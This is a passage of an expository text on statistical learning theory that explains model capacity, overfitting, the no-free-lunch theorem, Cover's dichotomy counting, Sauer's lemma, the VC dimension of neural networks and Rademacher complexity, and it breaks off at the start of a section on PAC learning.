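# Model Capacity and Generalisation: Why a Learner That Can Fit Anything May Predict Badly

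## How a model can fit every training example and fail on new ones

A machine learning program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Generalisation is how well the rule works on cases outside those examples, and capacity is the range of rules the program can express. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) traces the idea of capacity to work by Thomas Cover in 1965, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis then developed into a theory of when good results on examples carry over to new cases. The classical advice from this theory is to limit capacity, because a program that can express any rule can reproduce its examples perfectly and still predict badly. Yet many large neural networks have enough capacity to store all their training data and often still predict well. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*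 (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) describes this combination as poorly understood.

### Learners, rules and errors

A learner is a procedure that takes training data and returns a rule. The training data are pairs of an input and its label, and the rule (also called a hypothesis) assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs not in the data. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of all rules it can choose from. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Each input is a pair of numbers, and each label is "tasty" or "not tasty". One possible hypothesis class is the set of all upright rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, where each rectangle represents the rule that papayas inside it are tasty and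 those outside it are not.

For a rule h and m training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), the training error is the share of examples that h gets wrong:

training error(h) = (number of examples with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m

The true error is the probability of a mistake on a new example (x, y) from the same source:

true error(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A learner can compute its training error, but the true error depends on a source it cannot inspect, so practitioners estimate the true error with the test error, the error on examples held back from training. The most direct way to learn, called empirical risk minimisation, is to return whichever rule in the class has the lowest training error.

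The theory assumes that all examples, training and new, come from the same source, meaning that they are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. The distribution can be anything, and the learner knows nothing about it. Papayas from one market are therefore evidence about next week's papayas from the same market, but not about papayas from another island. Under this assumption, if a rule is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error equals its true error on average. Training error is a misleading estimate when the learner picks the rule after seeing the data, because it picks, from many candidates, one that happens to suit those examples.

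Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme case. Suppose half of all papayas are tasty, and the learner memorises every papaya in the sample with its label and answers "not tasty" for any other. Its training error is 0. Since colour and softness vary continuously, a new papaya has zero chance of exactly matching one in the sample, so the rule answers "not tasty" for every new papaya and is wrong about half of them. The gap between training error and error on new papayas is 1/2, even after ten million examples. Statisticians call this failure overfitting.

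### Eight inputs and 256 rules

Let an input be three bits, so that there are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and let each input have a label of 0 or 1. A rule assigns a label to every input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the same setup with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Suppose that the true rule copies the first bit, and that the training data cover every input except 110 and 111. A learner that can choose any of the 256 rules finds four that fit all six training labels.

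| Input | Training label | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four rules have a training error of 0. Two of them output 0 on 110 and two output 1, and the same is true for 111. Rule D is the true one, but nothing in the six examples favours it. A learner that picks among the four at random gets both unseen inputs right with probability 1/4, one right with probability 1/2 and neither right with probability 1/4, the same as tossing a coin for each input. The perfect fit is also no evidence that the learner chose the true rule, because the full class contains a perfect fit for every possible labelling of the six inputs. A training error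 of 0 was therefore certain whatever the labels were.

This example understates the problem because it has only eight possible inputs. If new examples fall evenly on them, three quarters repeat an input from the training data, and a randomly chosen rule that fits that data has an average true error of only 1/8. With ten bits there are 1,024 possible inputs, and after 1,000 different training examples, 2²⁴ rules (nearly 17 million) still fit. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so any training set covers almost none of them.

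Suppose the class is shrunk to eight rules: "always 0", "always 1", the three that copy a single bit, and the three that reverse one. The same six examples now leave only "copy the first bit", which is right on both 110 and 111. The label 0 on 000 eliminates "always 1" and the three reversed bits. The label 0 on 001 eliminates copying the third bit, the label 0 on 010 eliminates copying the second, and the label 1 on 100 eliminates "always 0". Any six inputs would work, because any two of the eight rules agree on at most four inputs, so labels for any five are enough to separate them. A training error of 0 is now informative too. The class can match only eight of the 64 ways to label the six inputs, so the chance of a perfect fit to coin-toss labels would be one in eight.

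The restriction worked because it was correct for this target. If the truth had been "first bit and second bit", which gives 1 only on 110 and 111, the six training labels would all be 0. "Always 0" would fit them perfectly, and the learner would be wrong on both remaining inputs despite zero training error. If the truth had been "the first two bits differ", even the best rule in the class would make two mistakes on the six training examples, so the training error would show the failure. More data cannot fix either case, because the class does not contain the true rule. If new examples fall evenly on the eight inputs, the best available rule has a true error of 1/4 against the "and" target and 1/2 against the "differ" target. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this minimum the approximation error.

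A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. The definition goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). One such basis is a restricted class of rules, and another is a preference for some rules over others. For example, a learner could keep all 256 rules but return one of the eight simple ones whenever one of them fits. On the six examples above, it would return "copy the first bit", as the restricted learner does. If all eight inputs later arrived with labels from the "and" rule, it could still express that rule.

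Capacity can mean two things. Representational capacity is the number of different labellings the hypothesis class can express, which is 256 for the full class and 8 for the small one. Effective capacity is the number a training procedure can reach. For example, a learner might store a table of eight entries, all 0 at the start, and be able to change at most two of them in training. The table can represent all 256 rules, but training can reach only 1 + 8 + 28 = 37. Arpit and colleagues define effective capacity as the set of rules that an algorithm returns for at least one data set. They count the whole training recipe as part of the algorithm, including the number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment, so longer training can raise effective capacity while the model stays the same. Effective capacity does not determine how a learner predicts on new inputs. The learner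 that prefers the eight simple rules and the learner that picks at random among perfect fits both have an effective capacity of 256, since the right data would lead either one to any rule, but they differ entirely in what they predict for 110 and 111.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that needs no bias and finds the right rule in any world. Suppose the set of inputs is finite, the training labels are correct, and every possible binary labelling of the inputs has equal weight as a target. Then every learner, averaged over all targets, mislabels exactly half of the inputs outside its training set.

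The proof takes any learner, any set of training inputs, and one input x outside that set. It pairs each target f with the target f′ that gives the opposite label on x and the same label everywhere else, so every target belongs to exactly one pair. Because f and f′ agree on all the training inputs, the learner receives identical data in both cases and returns the same rule h. Since f(x) and f′(x) differ, h(x) is wrong for exactly one of them, so the learner's average error on x over all targets is 1/2. The same holds for every other unseen input and every choice of training inputs, so the average over those is also 1/2. A randomised learner has the same average error, because if it errs on x with probability p against f, it errs with probability 1 − p against f′.

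In the three-bit world, the gains and losses of the learner with eight rules balance over all 256 targets, provided it breaks ties between equally good rules in some fixed way. For each of the 64 ways to label the six training inputs, it returns one rule, and four targets agree with those labels. One of the four matches the returned rule on both unseen inputs, two match it on one, and one matches it on neither. Over all targets, the learner therefore gets both unseen inputs right 64 times, one right 128 times and neither right 64 times. It gets both right on all eight targets in its own class. Reversing the labels of 110 and 111 in each of those eight produces eight other targets, on which the learner fits all six examples and misses both remaining inputs. For example, reversing those labels in "always 0" gives the "and" rule.

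One strange-looking consequence of the theorem concerns cross-validation, a common way to choose between learners. Cross-validation trains each learner on part of the data and keeps the one with the lowest error on the rest. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the learner with the highest error, and found that as many situations favour one method as the other.

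Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that gives a single bad case instead of an average. For any learner and any number m of training examples smaller than half the number of inputs, there is a source of examples for which some rule makes no mistakes, but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, returns a rule with a true error of at least 1/8. The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs. The m examples leave at least half of them unseen, and by the pairing argument the learner errs on half of those on average, so its average error over all targets is at least 1/4. For some target, then, its expected error is at least 1/4. Since the error never exceeds 1, it must reach 1/8 on that target with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8) / (1 − 1/8) = 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) puts this proof into a form that a computer can check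 line by line. Another learner with the right rule in a small class would succeed on the same source of examples.

Researchers disagree about how much the averaged theorem matters in practice, because it weights all targets equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weighting amounts to assuming that past labels have no bearing on future ones, so it is no surprise that nothing can learn. Wolpert put the burden of proof on the users of an algorithm, who he thought must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is his, because he gives no good reason for a uniform distribution over worlds, or for any distribution over them. Their reply seems right about the claim that all learners are equivalent. A weaker result holds without the equal weights, and it is enough here. No learner that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other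 learner would. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods do not work from data alone. Empirical risk minimisation also takes a hypothesis class, and the fair test is how well it does relative to that class. Knowledge about the problem enters through the choice of class.

### Fitting noise

Wrong labels cause failure even when the training data cover every input. Suppose the data contain each of the eight three-bit inputs once, the true rule is "copy the first bit", and one label is wrong, say a 0 on 110. The learner with 256 rules fits the whole table, including the error, and so answers 110 wrongly. No rule in the class of eight fits every example. "Copy the first bit" misses one, while every other rule in the class differs from the truth on at least four inputs and so misses at least three examples. The correct rule therefore has the lowest training error, and the small class's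 inability to fit every example helps here.

The nearest-neighbour classifier shows what noise costs when data are plentiful. It stores all the training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest stored input. Every training input is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is 0, provided no input occurs twice with different labels. Suppose that each input has a definite correct label, and that chance flips 10% of all labels, in the training data and in new examples alike. As the training set grows, the nearest stored input comes so close to the new one that the two almost always share the same correct label. The classifier's answer then disagrees with the new example's label exactly when chance has flipped one of the two labels and left the other alone:

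P(disagreement) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

When the training label and the new label are both flipped, they still match. So a classifier that fits every training example disagrees with 18% of new labels, while the best possible rule, which always gives the correct label, disagrees only with the 10% that are wrong. Measured against the correct labels, the error rates are 10% and 0. More data would not lower these rates, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply.

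Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved the general result behind this figure. Let η(x) be the probability that the label at x is 1, and R* the lowest error any rule can achieve. As the training set grows, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error tends to the average of 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which is at most 2R*(1 − R*). Cover and Hart's proof needed conditions on how smoothly the data vary, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the result holds for every distribution of numerical inputs. In the example, η is 0.1 or 0.9 everywhere and R* is 0.1, so the error equals the upper limit. With 1% of labels flipped, it would be 1.98%, about twice the minimum.

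An error of 18% is higher than necessary but well below the 50% expected from guessing. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, call this tempered overfitting, in which the error settles between the best possible level and chance as data accumulate. They call overfitting "benign" if the error falls to the best possible level and "catastrophic" if it ends up no better than chance. They also classify neural networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly as tempered.

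The harm a memorised mistake does depends on how large a region of inputs it affects. The nearest-neighbour classifier extends each stored label to the whole region around its input, so wrong labels determine its predictions for about a tenth of new cases. A variant takes a majority vote among the k nearest stored inputs. If k grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of examples, the correct labels outvote the wrong ones and the error falls to the minimum of 10%. Because this variant ignores the noise, it no longer reproduces its training data.

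The class of eight rules coped with missing inputs and a wrong label only because it was well chosen. Counting rules was enough to compare 8 with 256, but it doesn't work for infinite classes, such as the rectangles on the papaya plane or neural networks with real-valued weights. Advice about restricting those classes needs another measure of richness, and the classical one is the VC dimension. A further question is how much richness a given number of examples can support. Restriction may also not be the only way to predict well, since a learner that kept all 256 rules but preferred the simple ones predicted just as well from the six examples as one that had only eight to choose from.

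## Counting the classifications a model can produce

One way to measure the richness of an infinite class of rules is to count the different labellings they produce on a finite set of points. With two labels, ten points have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings, so any class, finite or infinite, produces between 1 and 1,024 of them.

### Lines through points in a plane

A dichotomy of a set of points is one way of labelling each point 0 or 1, so m points have 2ᵐ dichotomies. One example of a class of rules is the set of all rules that draw a straight line and label one side 1 and the other side 0. Lines can produce all eight dichotomies of three points that do not lie on a common line. Two of the eight give all three points the same label, which a line with all the points on one side achieves, and the other six separate one point from the other two. A class shatters a set of points if it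 can produce every dichotomy of the set, so lines shatter these three points.

On four points, no three of them in line, lines produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing dichotomies put the ends of one diagonal in one class and the ends of the other diagonal in the other. No line can do this because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the missing dichotomies separate the inner point from the outer three. No line can do this either, because any side of a line that contains all three corners also contains the whole triangle. On ten such points, lines produce only 92 of the 1,024 dichotomies.

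The count depends on where the points are. Three points on a common line have only six dichotomies that a line can produce, because no line separates the middle point from both of the outer ones. The growth function removes this dependence by taking the largest count over all possible placements of m points. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, write it for a class H as

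Π(m) = max over x₁, …, xₘ of |{(h(x₁), …, h(xₘ)) : h in H}|

where the bars count the distinct rows of labels. For lines, Π(3) = 8, Π(4) = 14 and Π(10) = 92. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or equivalently the largest m for which Π(m) = 2ᵐ. It is 3 for lines, since they shatter some set of three points and no set of four. If a class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

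The class of upright rectangles from the papaya example has a VC dimension of 4. If four points sit at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond, then for every subset of them some rectangle contains that subset and leaves out the rest. Among any five points, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point contains all five, so no rectangle contains only those points. Shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ rules, so a finite class of K rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K. The class of all 256 rules on three bits reaches this limit, with a VC dimension of 8. So does the class of eight simple rules, which shatters the inputs 100, 010 and 001 and has a VC dimension of 3.

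### Cover's counting formula

The figures 8, 14 and 92 come from a formula that covers boundaries in any number of dimensions. A linear unit multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum w·x is positive and 0 if it is negative. A line in the plane is the case d = 3, where every point has a third coordinate equal to 1 and the weight on that coordinate acts as a threshold. Let C(N, d) be the number of dichotomies that the unit can produce on N points in general position, which means that any d of the points are linearly independent. For points in the plane, this means that no three lie on a line.

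*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts the dichotomies by adding one point at a time. Suppose a new point x is added to N existing points. Each dichotomy that the unit produces on the old points extends to x in at least one way, and we need to count those that extend in both. If some weight vector w produces the dichotomy and its boundary passes exactly through x, so that w·x = 0, then a slight tilt puts x on either side without changing how the other points are classified. Conversely, suppose that two weight vectors agree on all the old points but disagree on x. Every weighted average of the two also agrees with them on the old points, and one of these averages has w·x = 0.

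The dichotomies that extend both ways are therefore exactly those that the unit can produce under the condition w·x = 0. This condition uses up one degree of freedom and leaves a unit with d − 1 weights, so there are C(N, d − 1) of them. Hence

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A single point has two dichotomies however many weights the unit has, so C(1, d) = 2. If the unit has one weight, only the sign of that weight affects the classification, so C(N, 1) = 2. The recurrence gives the other values of C(N, d).

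| Weights | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
| All dichotomies | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The 14 for three weights and four points, for example, is 8 + 6. Pascal's triangle follows the same rule of adding neighbours, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, unrolls the recurrence step by step to reach the closed form:

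C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

With ten points and three weights this gives 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92. The count is the same for any ten points in general position. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the formula to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli and the three-dimensional case to Jakob Steiner in 1826. Both were counting the regions formed when planes through a common point divide space. This is the same problem as counting dichotomies, because each training point cuts the space of weight vectors in two, and all the vectors within one region produce the same dichotomy.

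The same theory covers curved boundaries if the formula for the boundary is linear in its weights. A circle in the plane is a linear rule on the four quantities 1, x, y and x² + y², so circles produce C(10, 4) = 260 dichotomies of ten points, provided no four lie on a common circle or line. Ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas together need six quantities and produce 764. Each extra weight increases the number of dichotomies the class can produce.

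### Two random patterns per weight

Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the share of all dichotomies that a linear unit can produce. This share equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. It stays at 1 until N exceeds d, so a linear unit with d weights has a VC dimension of d. Tang (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the VC dimension as p + 1 for p inputs, which counts the threshold as an extra weight.

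At N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so either the heads or the tails number at most d − 1, but never both. The two cases are equally likely, so the share is exactly 1/2. In the table, this is 2 of 4 dichotomies for one weight, 8 of 16 for two and 32 of 64 for three. The larger the unit, the more sharply the share falls around N = 2d. With 100 weights, a linear unit can produce about 93% of the dichotomies of 180 points and about 9% of those of 220. With 1,000 weights, the shares are above 99.999% for 1,800 points and about 0.001% for 2,200. A large unit can therefore almost certainly reproduce random labels on fewer than two points per weight, but almost certainly not on more. For this reason Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, took 2d as the natural separating capacity of a family of surfaces with d degrees of freedom.

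Cover's 1964 report also examined the unit's predictions for points outside the training set. A new point is ambiguous if some boundary that fits all the training labels puts it in one class and another puts it in the other. The argument behind the recurrence shows that this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) dichotomies. For lines and ten training points, the share is 20/92, or about 22%. For a large unit, almost every new point is ambiguous up to two examples per weight. The share then falls slowly, to 1/2 at three examples per weight and 1/3 at four. A large unit can almost never fit random labels perfectly at three examples per weight, but when it can, half of new points are still ambiguous. Cover pointed out that this calculation uses random labels. Real categories tend to cluster, and training methods often place the boundary midway between them. Both could make predictions better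 than the count suggests.

In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner arrived at the same capacity by measuring weights instead of counting dichotomies. Her calculation, which Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, set out, takes random patterns with random labels and asks what fraction of all weight vectors of a fixed length classifies every pattern correctly. Each additional pattern shrinks this fraction. Two weight vectors picked at random from those that remain point in more and more similar directions, and the capacity is the number of patterns per weight at which they coincide. If every pattern must also lie on the correct side by a margin κ, in units of the weighted sum's standard deviation, the capacity is

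α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (κ + y)² e^(−y²/2) / √(2π) dy, with y running from −κ to infinity

With κ = 0 the integral is half the variance of a standard normal variable, which is 1/2, so α = 2. A margin of one standard deviation lowers the capacity to about 0.52. Gardner's method, borrowed from the physics of disordered materials, was not rigorous, but Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes that mathematicians have since proved the threshold for all κ ≥ 0. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, observed that the set of solutions is convex, so good algorithms can reach the full capacity.

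The method also handles weights that can only be +1 or −1, where Cover's argument fails because the boundary cannot shift by small amounts. There are only 2ᵈ vectors of d such weights, so they produce at most 2ᵈ of the 2ᴺ dichotomies, and the capacity cannot exceed one pattern per weight. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted a capacity of about 0.833. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved that the capacity is at least this, and Huang proved that it is at most this, but each proof depended on a numerical condition that nobody had verified rigorously. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, completed the proof by verifying both conditions with computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. Limiting each weight to a single bit therefore reduces a linear unit's capacity by a little under 60%.

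A linear unit can store a number of random patterns equal to twice its VC dimension. For multilayer networks of threshold units, Ji and Psaltis proved only a looser relation in *The VC-Dimension versus the Statistical Capacity of Multilayer Networks*, that the number of storable random patterns is at most a constant multiple of the VC dimension. A method for storing random patterns therefore gives a lower bound on the VC dimension. Ji and Psaltis concluded that generalisation sets in after memorisation, because training error reliably indicates error on new examples for every network of the architecture only once the examples outnumber the patterns the architecture can memorise. A particular network may predict well with fewer examples.

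### Sauer's lemma

Lines can produce all dichotomies of three points, most of those of four and very few of those of twenty. Sauer's lemma shows that every class of finite VC dimension follows this pattern. Either the growth function equals 2ᵐ for every m, or the class has a finite VC dimension d, and then for every m larger than d

Π(m) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ

where e ≈ 2.718. A growth function is therefore either exponential forever or, past the VC dimension, no larger than a polynomial of degree d. Nothing in between, such as 1.5ᵐ for all large m, can occur.

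The proof adds points one by one, as Cover's does. Take m points and a class of VC dimension d, and set one point x aside. The number of dichotomies of all m points equals the number of dichotomies of the other m − 1 points, plus the number of those that extend to x both ways. The dichotomies that extend both ways cannot shatter d of the remaining points, because the class would then shatter those d points together with x, which makes d + 1. They therefore behave like a class of VC dimension at most d − 1. If B(m, d) is the largest number of dichotomies possible, it follows that

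B(m, d) ≤ B(m − 1, d) + B(m − 1, d − 1)

This is Cover's recurrence again, with an inequality because an arbitrary class may do worse. It gives

B(m, d) ≤ (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d)

Multiplying each term (m choose k) by (m/d)^(d−k), which is at least 1, gives a simpler upper bound on the sum. The new total is at most (m/d)ᵈ (1 + d/m)ᵐ. Since (1 + d/m)ᵐ is at most eᵈ, the original sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ.

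Some classes reach the bound exactly. Intervals on the number line, which label everything between two endpoints 1, have a VC dimension of 2 and produce 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 dichotomies of m points. The bound is loose for lines in the plane, but it still soon falls far below the number of all possible dichotomies as m grows.

| Points | All dichotomies | Sauer's bound for VC dimension 3 | Dichotomies that lines produce |
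|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 744 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,951 | 382 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 744,000 | 9,902 |

If 20 points have coin-toss labels, the probability that a line fits them perfectly is about 0.04%. A perfect fit on 20 real examples is therefore evidence of a pattern, just as it was for the class of eight rules on six inputs. The lemma extends this reasoning to infinite classes and quantifies it. The sample-size guarantees in the next section depend on that result.

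### One parameter with unlimited capacity

Counting a model's parameters is not always enough to determine its VC dimension. For a linear unit, the VC dimension equals the number of weights. But the rule sign(sin(wx)), which takes a single number x as input and has one adjustable parameter w, has infinite VC dimension.

To see why, take the points x = 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᵐ and any choice of plus or minus sign for each. Write a 1 for each minus and a 0 for each plus, add a final 1, and read the result as the binary digits of a fraction a. Then set w = πa. Multiplying a by 2ᵏ moves its binary point k places to the right, so the whole-number part of 2ᵏa ends in the k-th digit. The sine of πz is positive when the whole-number part of z is even and negative when it is odd, so that digit alone determines the sign at 2ᵏ. For the points 2, 4 and 8 with signs minus, plus, minus, the digits are 1011, so a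 = 11/16 and w ≈ 2.16. The values of wx are 1.375π, 2.75π and 5.5π, and their sines are negative, positive and negative, as required.

The parameter w stores the labels, using one binary digit for each. A computer that stores w in 32 bits can represent at most 2³² different rules, so the VC dimension of those rules is at most 32. The infinite VC dimension also depends on choosing the points well. For example, no value of w gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the signs plus, plus, minus, plus. Up to multiples of 2π, the first three signs force w to lie between π/3 and π/2, where sin(4w) is negative.

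Gardner's capacity changes in a similar way. Benatti and colleagues replaced the single step of a linear unit with an oscillating function and found that the number of random patterns per weight it can classify grows without limit as the frequency rises. They traced their quantum model's gain entirely to the shape of this function, which an ordinary computer could imitate, and so called it a "pseudo quantum advantage".

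A model can also have many parameters and little capacity. The rule that outputs the sign of (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀) × x has a thousand parameters, but they affect the output only through their sum. It therefore produces two dichotomies of any set of positive numbers, the same two as a rule with one weight.

### The VC dimension of neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of units, so a bound on its capacity has to account for how the units combine. Baum and Haussler gave one for networks of threshold units, which output one of two values, as a linear unit does. With W weights in total, including thresholds, and N now standing for the number of units, they proved

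VC dimension < 2W log₂(eN)

The proof bounds the number of dichotomies unit by unit. The number of ways the first unit can split m points is at most its growth function at m. Once its weights are fixed, the next unit has definite inputs, so its own growth function bounds the number of ways it can split them. The same holds for each later unit, so the number of dichotomies for the whole network is at most the product of its units' growth functions. A unit with dᵢ weights has VC dimension dᵢ, so by Sauer's lemma its growth function is at most (em/dᵢ)^dᵢ. For a fixed total of W weights across N units, the product of these bounds is largest when every unit has W/N weights, which gives at most (Nem/W)ᵂ dichotomies. At m = 2W log₂(eN) this is smaller than 2ᵐ, so the network cannot shatter that many points.

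A network with 100 inputs, one layer of 50 units and one output unit has 50 × 101 + 51 = 5,101 weights and 51 units, so the upper bound on its VC dimension is about 72,600. Baum and Haussler also proved a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, which is 5,000 here. The VC dimension is therefore between about one and fourteen points per weight.

Baum and Haussler left open whether their sample-size bound needed its logarithmic factor. Many researchers conjectured that the VC dimension grows only in proportion to W, since it is hard to see how a network's VC dimension could exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions. Maass (1994) disproved the conjecture in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* by constructing, for any n that is a power of 2, a network of threshold units with at most 17n² connections that shatters n² log₂ n points.

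In Maass's construction, an input switches on one of n positions p, one of n positions q and one of log₂ n positions b. The input's label is the b-th bit of a string assigned to the pair (p, q). Suppose that, for a fixed q, each of the n possible strings is assigned to exactly one p. One weight per string can then record its p as a whole number from 1 to n, so each weight holds log₂ n bits of information. The units compare p with these stored numbers to find the right string and then read off the bit. Arbitrary labels need not produce this one-to-one pairing of strings and positions, so the network combines four such pairings to reproduce them. The sine rule similarly stores labels in the digits of a single parameter, but Maass's weights are whole numbers of modest size.

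The logarithm matters more for the theory than for networks of ordinary size. Because of the factor 17, this construction shatters more points than it has connections only when n reaches 2¹⁷, which takes roughly 275 billion connections.

Most modern networks use units that can output more than two values. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest possible VC dimension lies between c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W, where c and C are constants. The two bounds grow at the same rate unless the number of layers is nearly as large as the number of weights.

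| Units | Largest VC dimension, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W |
| ReLU | between W L log(W/L) and W L log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | between W L log(W/L) and W L² + W L log W |

Depth increases the capacity of threshold networks only by adding weights. It has a further effect in ReLU networks because their units pass real numbers from layer to layer, and the digits of a real number can hold many labels. Bartlett and colleagues' construction stores a list of labels as the binary digits of one weight. The first layer selects the weight that holds the required label, and the later layers extract its digits. In one version, a network with 53 layers and 1,322 weights shatters 10,000 points. Their upper bound replaces the depth L with an average that is close to L if most weights are near the input and close to 1 if most are near the output, since an early weight influences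 every later layer.

These figures describe the best weights for the most favourable set of points. They include settings that training might never find, and they allow weights of any precision.

### Rademacher complexity

The growth function and the VC dimension both describe a class without reference to any particular data. Rademacher complexity, which takes its name from the mathematician Hans Rademacher, measures how well a class can match random signs on the data at hand. Let the rules output +1 or −1, let x₁, …, xₘ be the given inputs, and let σ₁, …, σₘ be independent coin tosses that are also +1 or −1. The complexity of a class H on these inputs is

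R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ)) ]

where E averages over the coin tosses. The quantity inside the maximum is 1 if the rule matches every sign, 0 if it matches half of them and −1 if it matches none. It equals 1 minus twice the training error of the rule on the random labels. A class with a single rule has a complexity of 0, because one rule matches half the signs on average, and a class that shatters the inputs has a complexity of 1.

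The class of eight rules on six inputs from the previous section falls in between. The best-fitting rule for each of the 64 patterns of signs matches all six signs in 8 cases, misses one in 36 and misses two in 20. The complexity is (8 × 1 + 36 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3) / 64 ≈ 0.60, compared with 1 for the class of all 256 rules. Unlike the growth function, this measure also counts partial matches.

Empirical Rademacher complexity also changes with the inputs. For lines in the plane, it is 1 for three points that don't lie on a common line. For three different points on a common line it is 0.83, because even the best line gets one point wrong for two of the eight sign patterns. For three copies of the same point it is 0.5. The VC dimension of the class is 3 in all three cases.

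In high dimensions, a model's VC dimension can be much larger than the number of points it can shatter in a particular data set. A linear unit that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels has 785 weights, including the threshold, and can shatter 785 images in general position. If the images in a data set vary in only two ways, however, they all lie on one plane in the space of pixels. The unit can then separate them only with a straight line in that plane, and it produces at most 92 of the 1,024 dichotomies of any ten. The VC dimension is still 785, because it is defined by the most favourable images anywhere in the space, whereas Rademacher complexity reflects the simpler structure of the actual data.

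If a class produces K dichotomies on m given inputs, its complexity on those inputs is at most √(2 ln K / m). For lines, this bound is 0.43 for 100 points and 0.17 for 1,000. It tends to zero for any class of finite VC dimension because, by Sauer's lemma, ln K then grows only logarithmically with m. The sine rule has a complexity of 1 on the points 2, 4, 8 and so on, however many there are. The definition also extends to rules that output real numbers, so unlike the VC dimension, it can reflect the size of a model's weights.

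An experimenter can also estimate Rademacher complexity directly, by replacing the labels in a data set with coin tosses, training the model on them, recording how well it fits, and repeating with new tosses. The formula uses the best rule in the whole class for each set of tosses, so the result is an underestimate if training misses that rule. This makes the estimate closer to a measure of effective capacity.

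## How many examples a given capacity requires

A perfect fit is stronger evidence when the class can produce fewer labellings. Turning this into a guarantee requires choosing two numbers in advance. The first, ε (epsilon), is the largest true error one will accept, and the second, δ (delta), is the largest acceptable probability that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a worse rule. δ must be above zero because a newcomer's first hundred papayas could all be unripe by chance. If a learner returns a rule with true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, its result is "probably approximately correct". Leslie Valiant proposed this framework, usually called PAC learning, in 1984. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough whatever the source of examples and whichever rule in the class is true. The smallest such number is the sample complexity.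 Valiant also required the learner to run in a reasonable time.

### Finite classes

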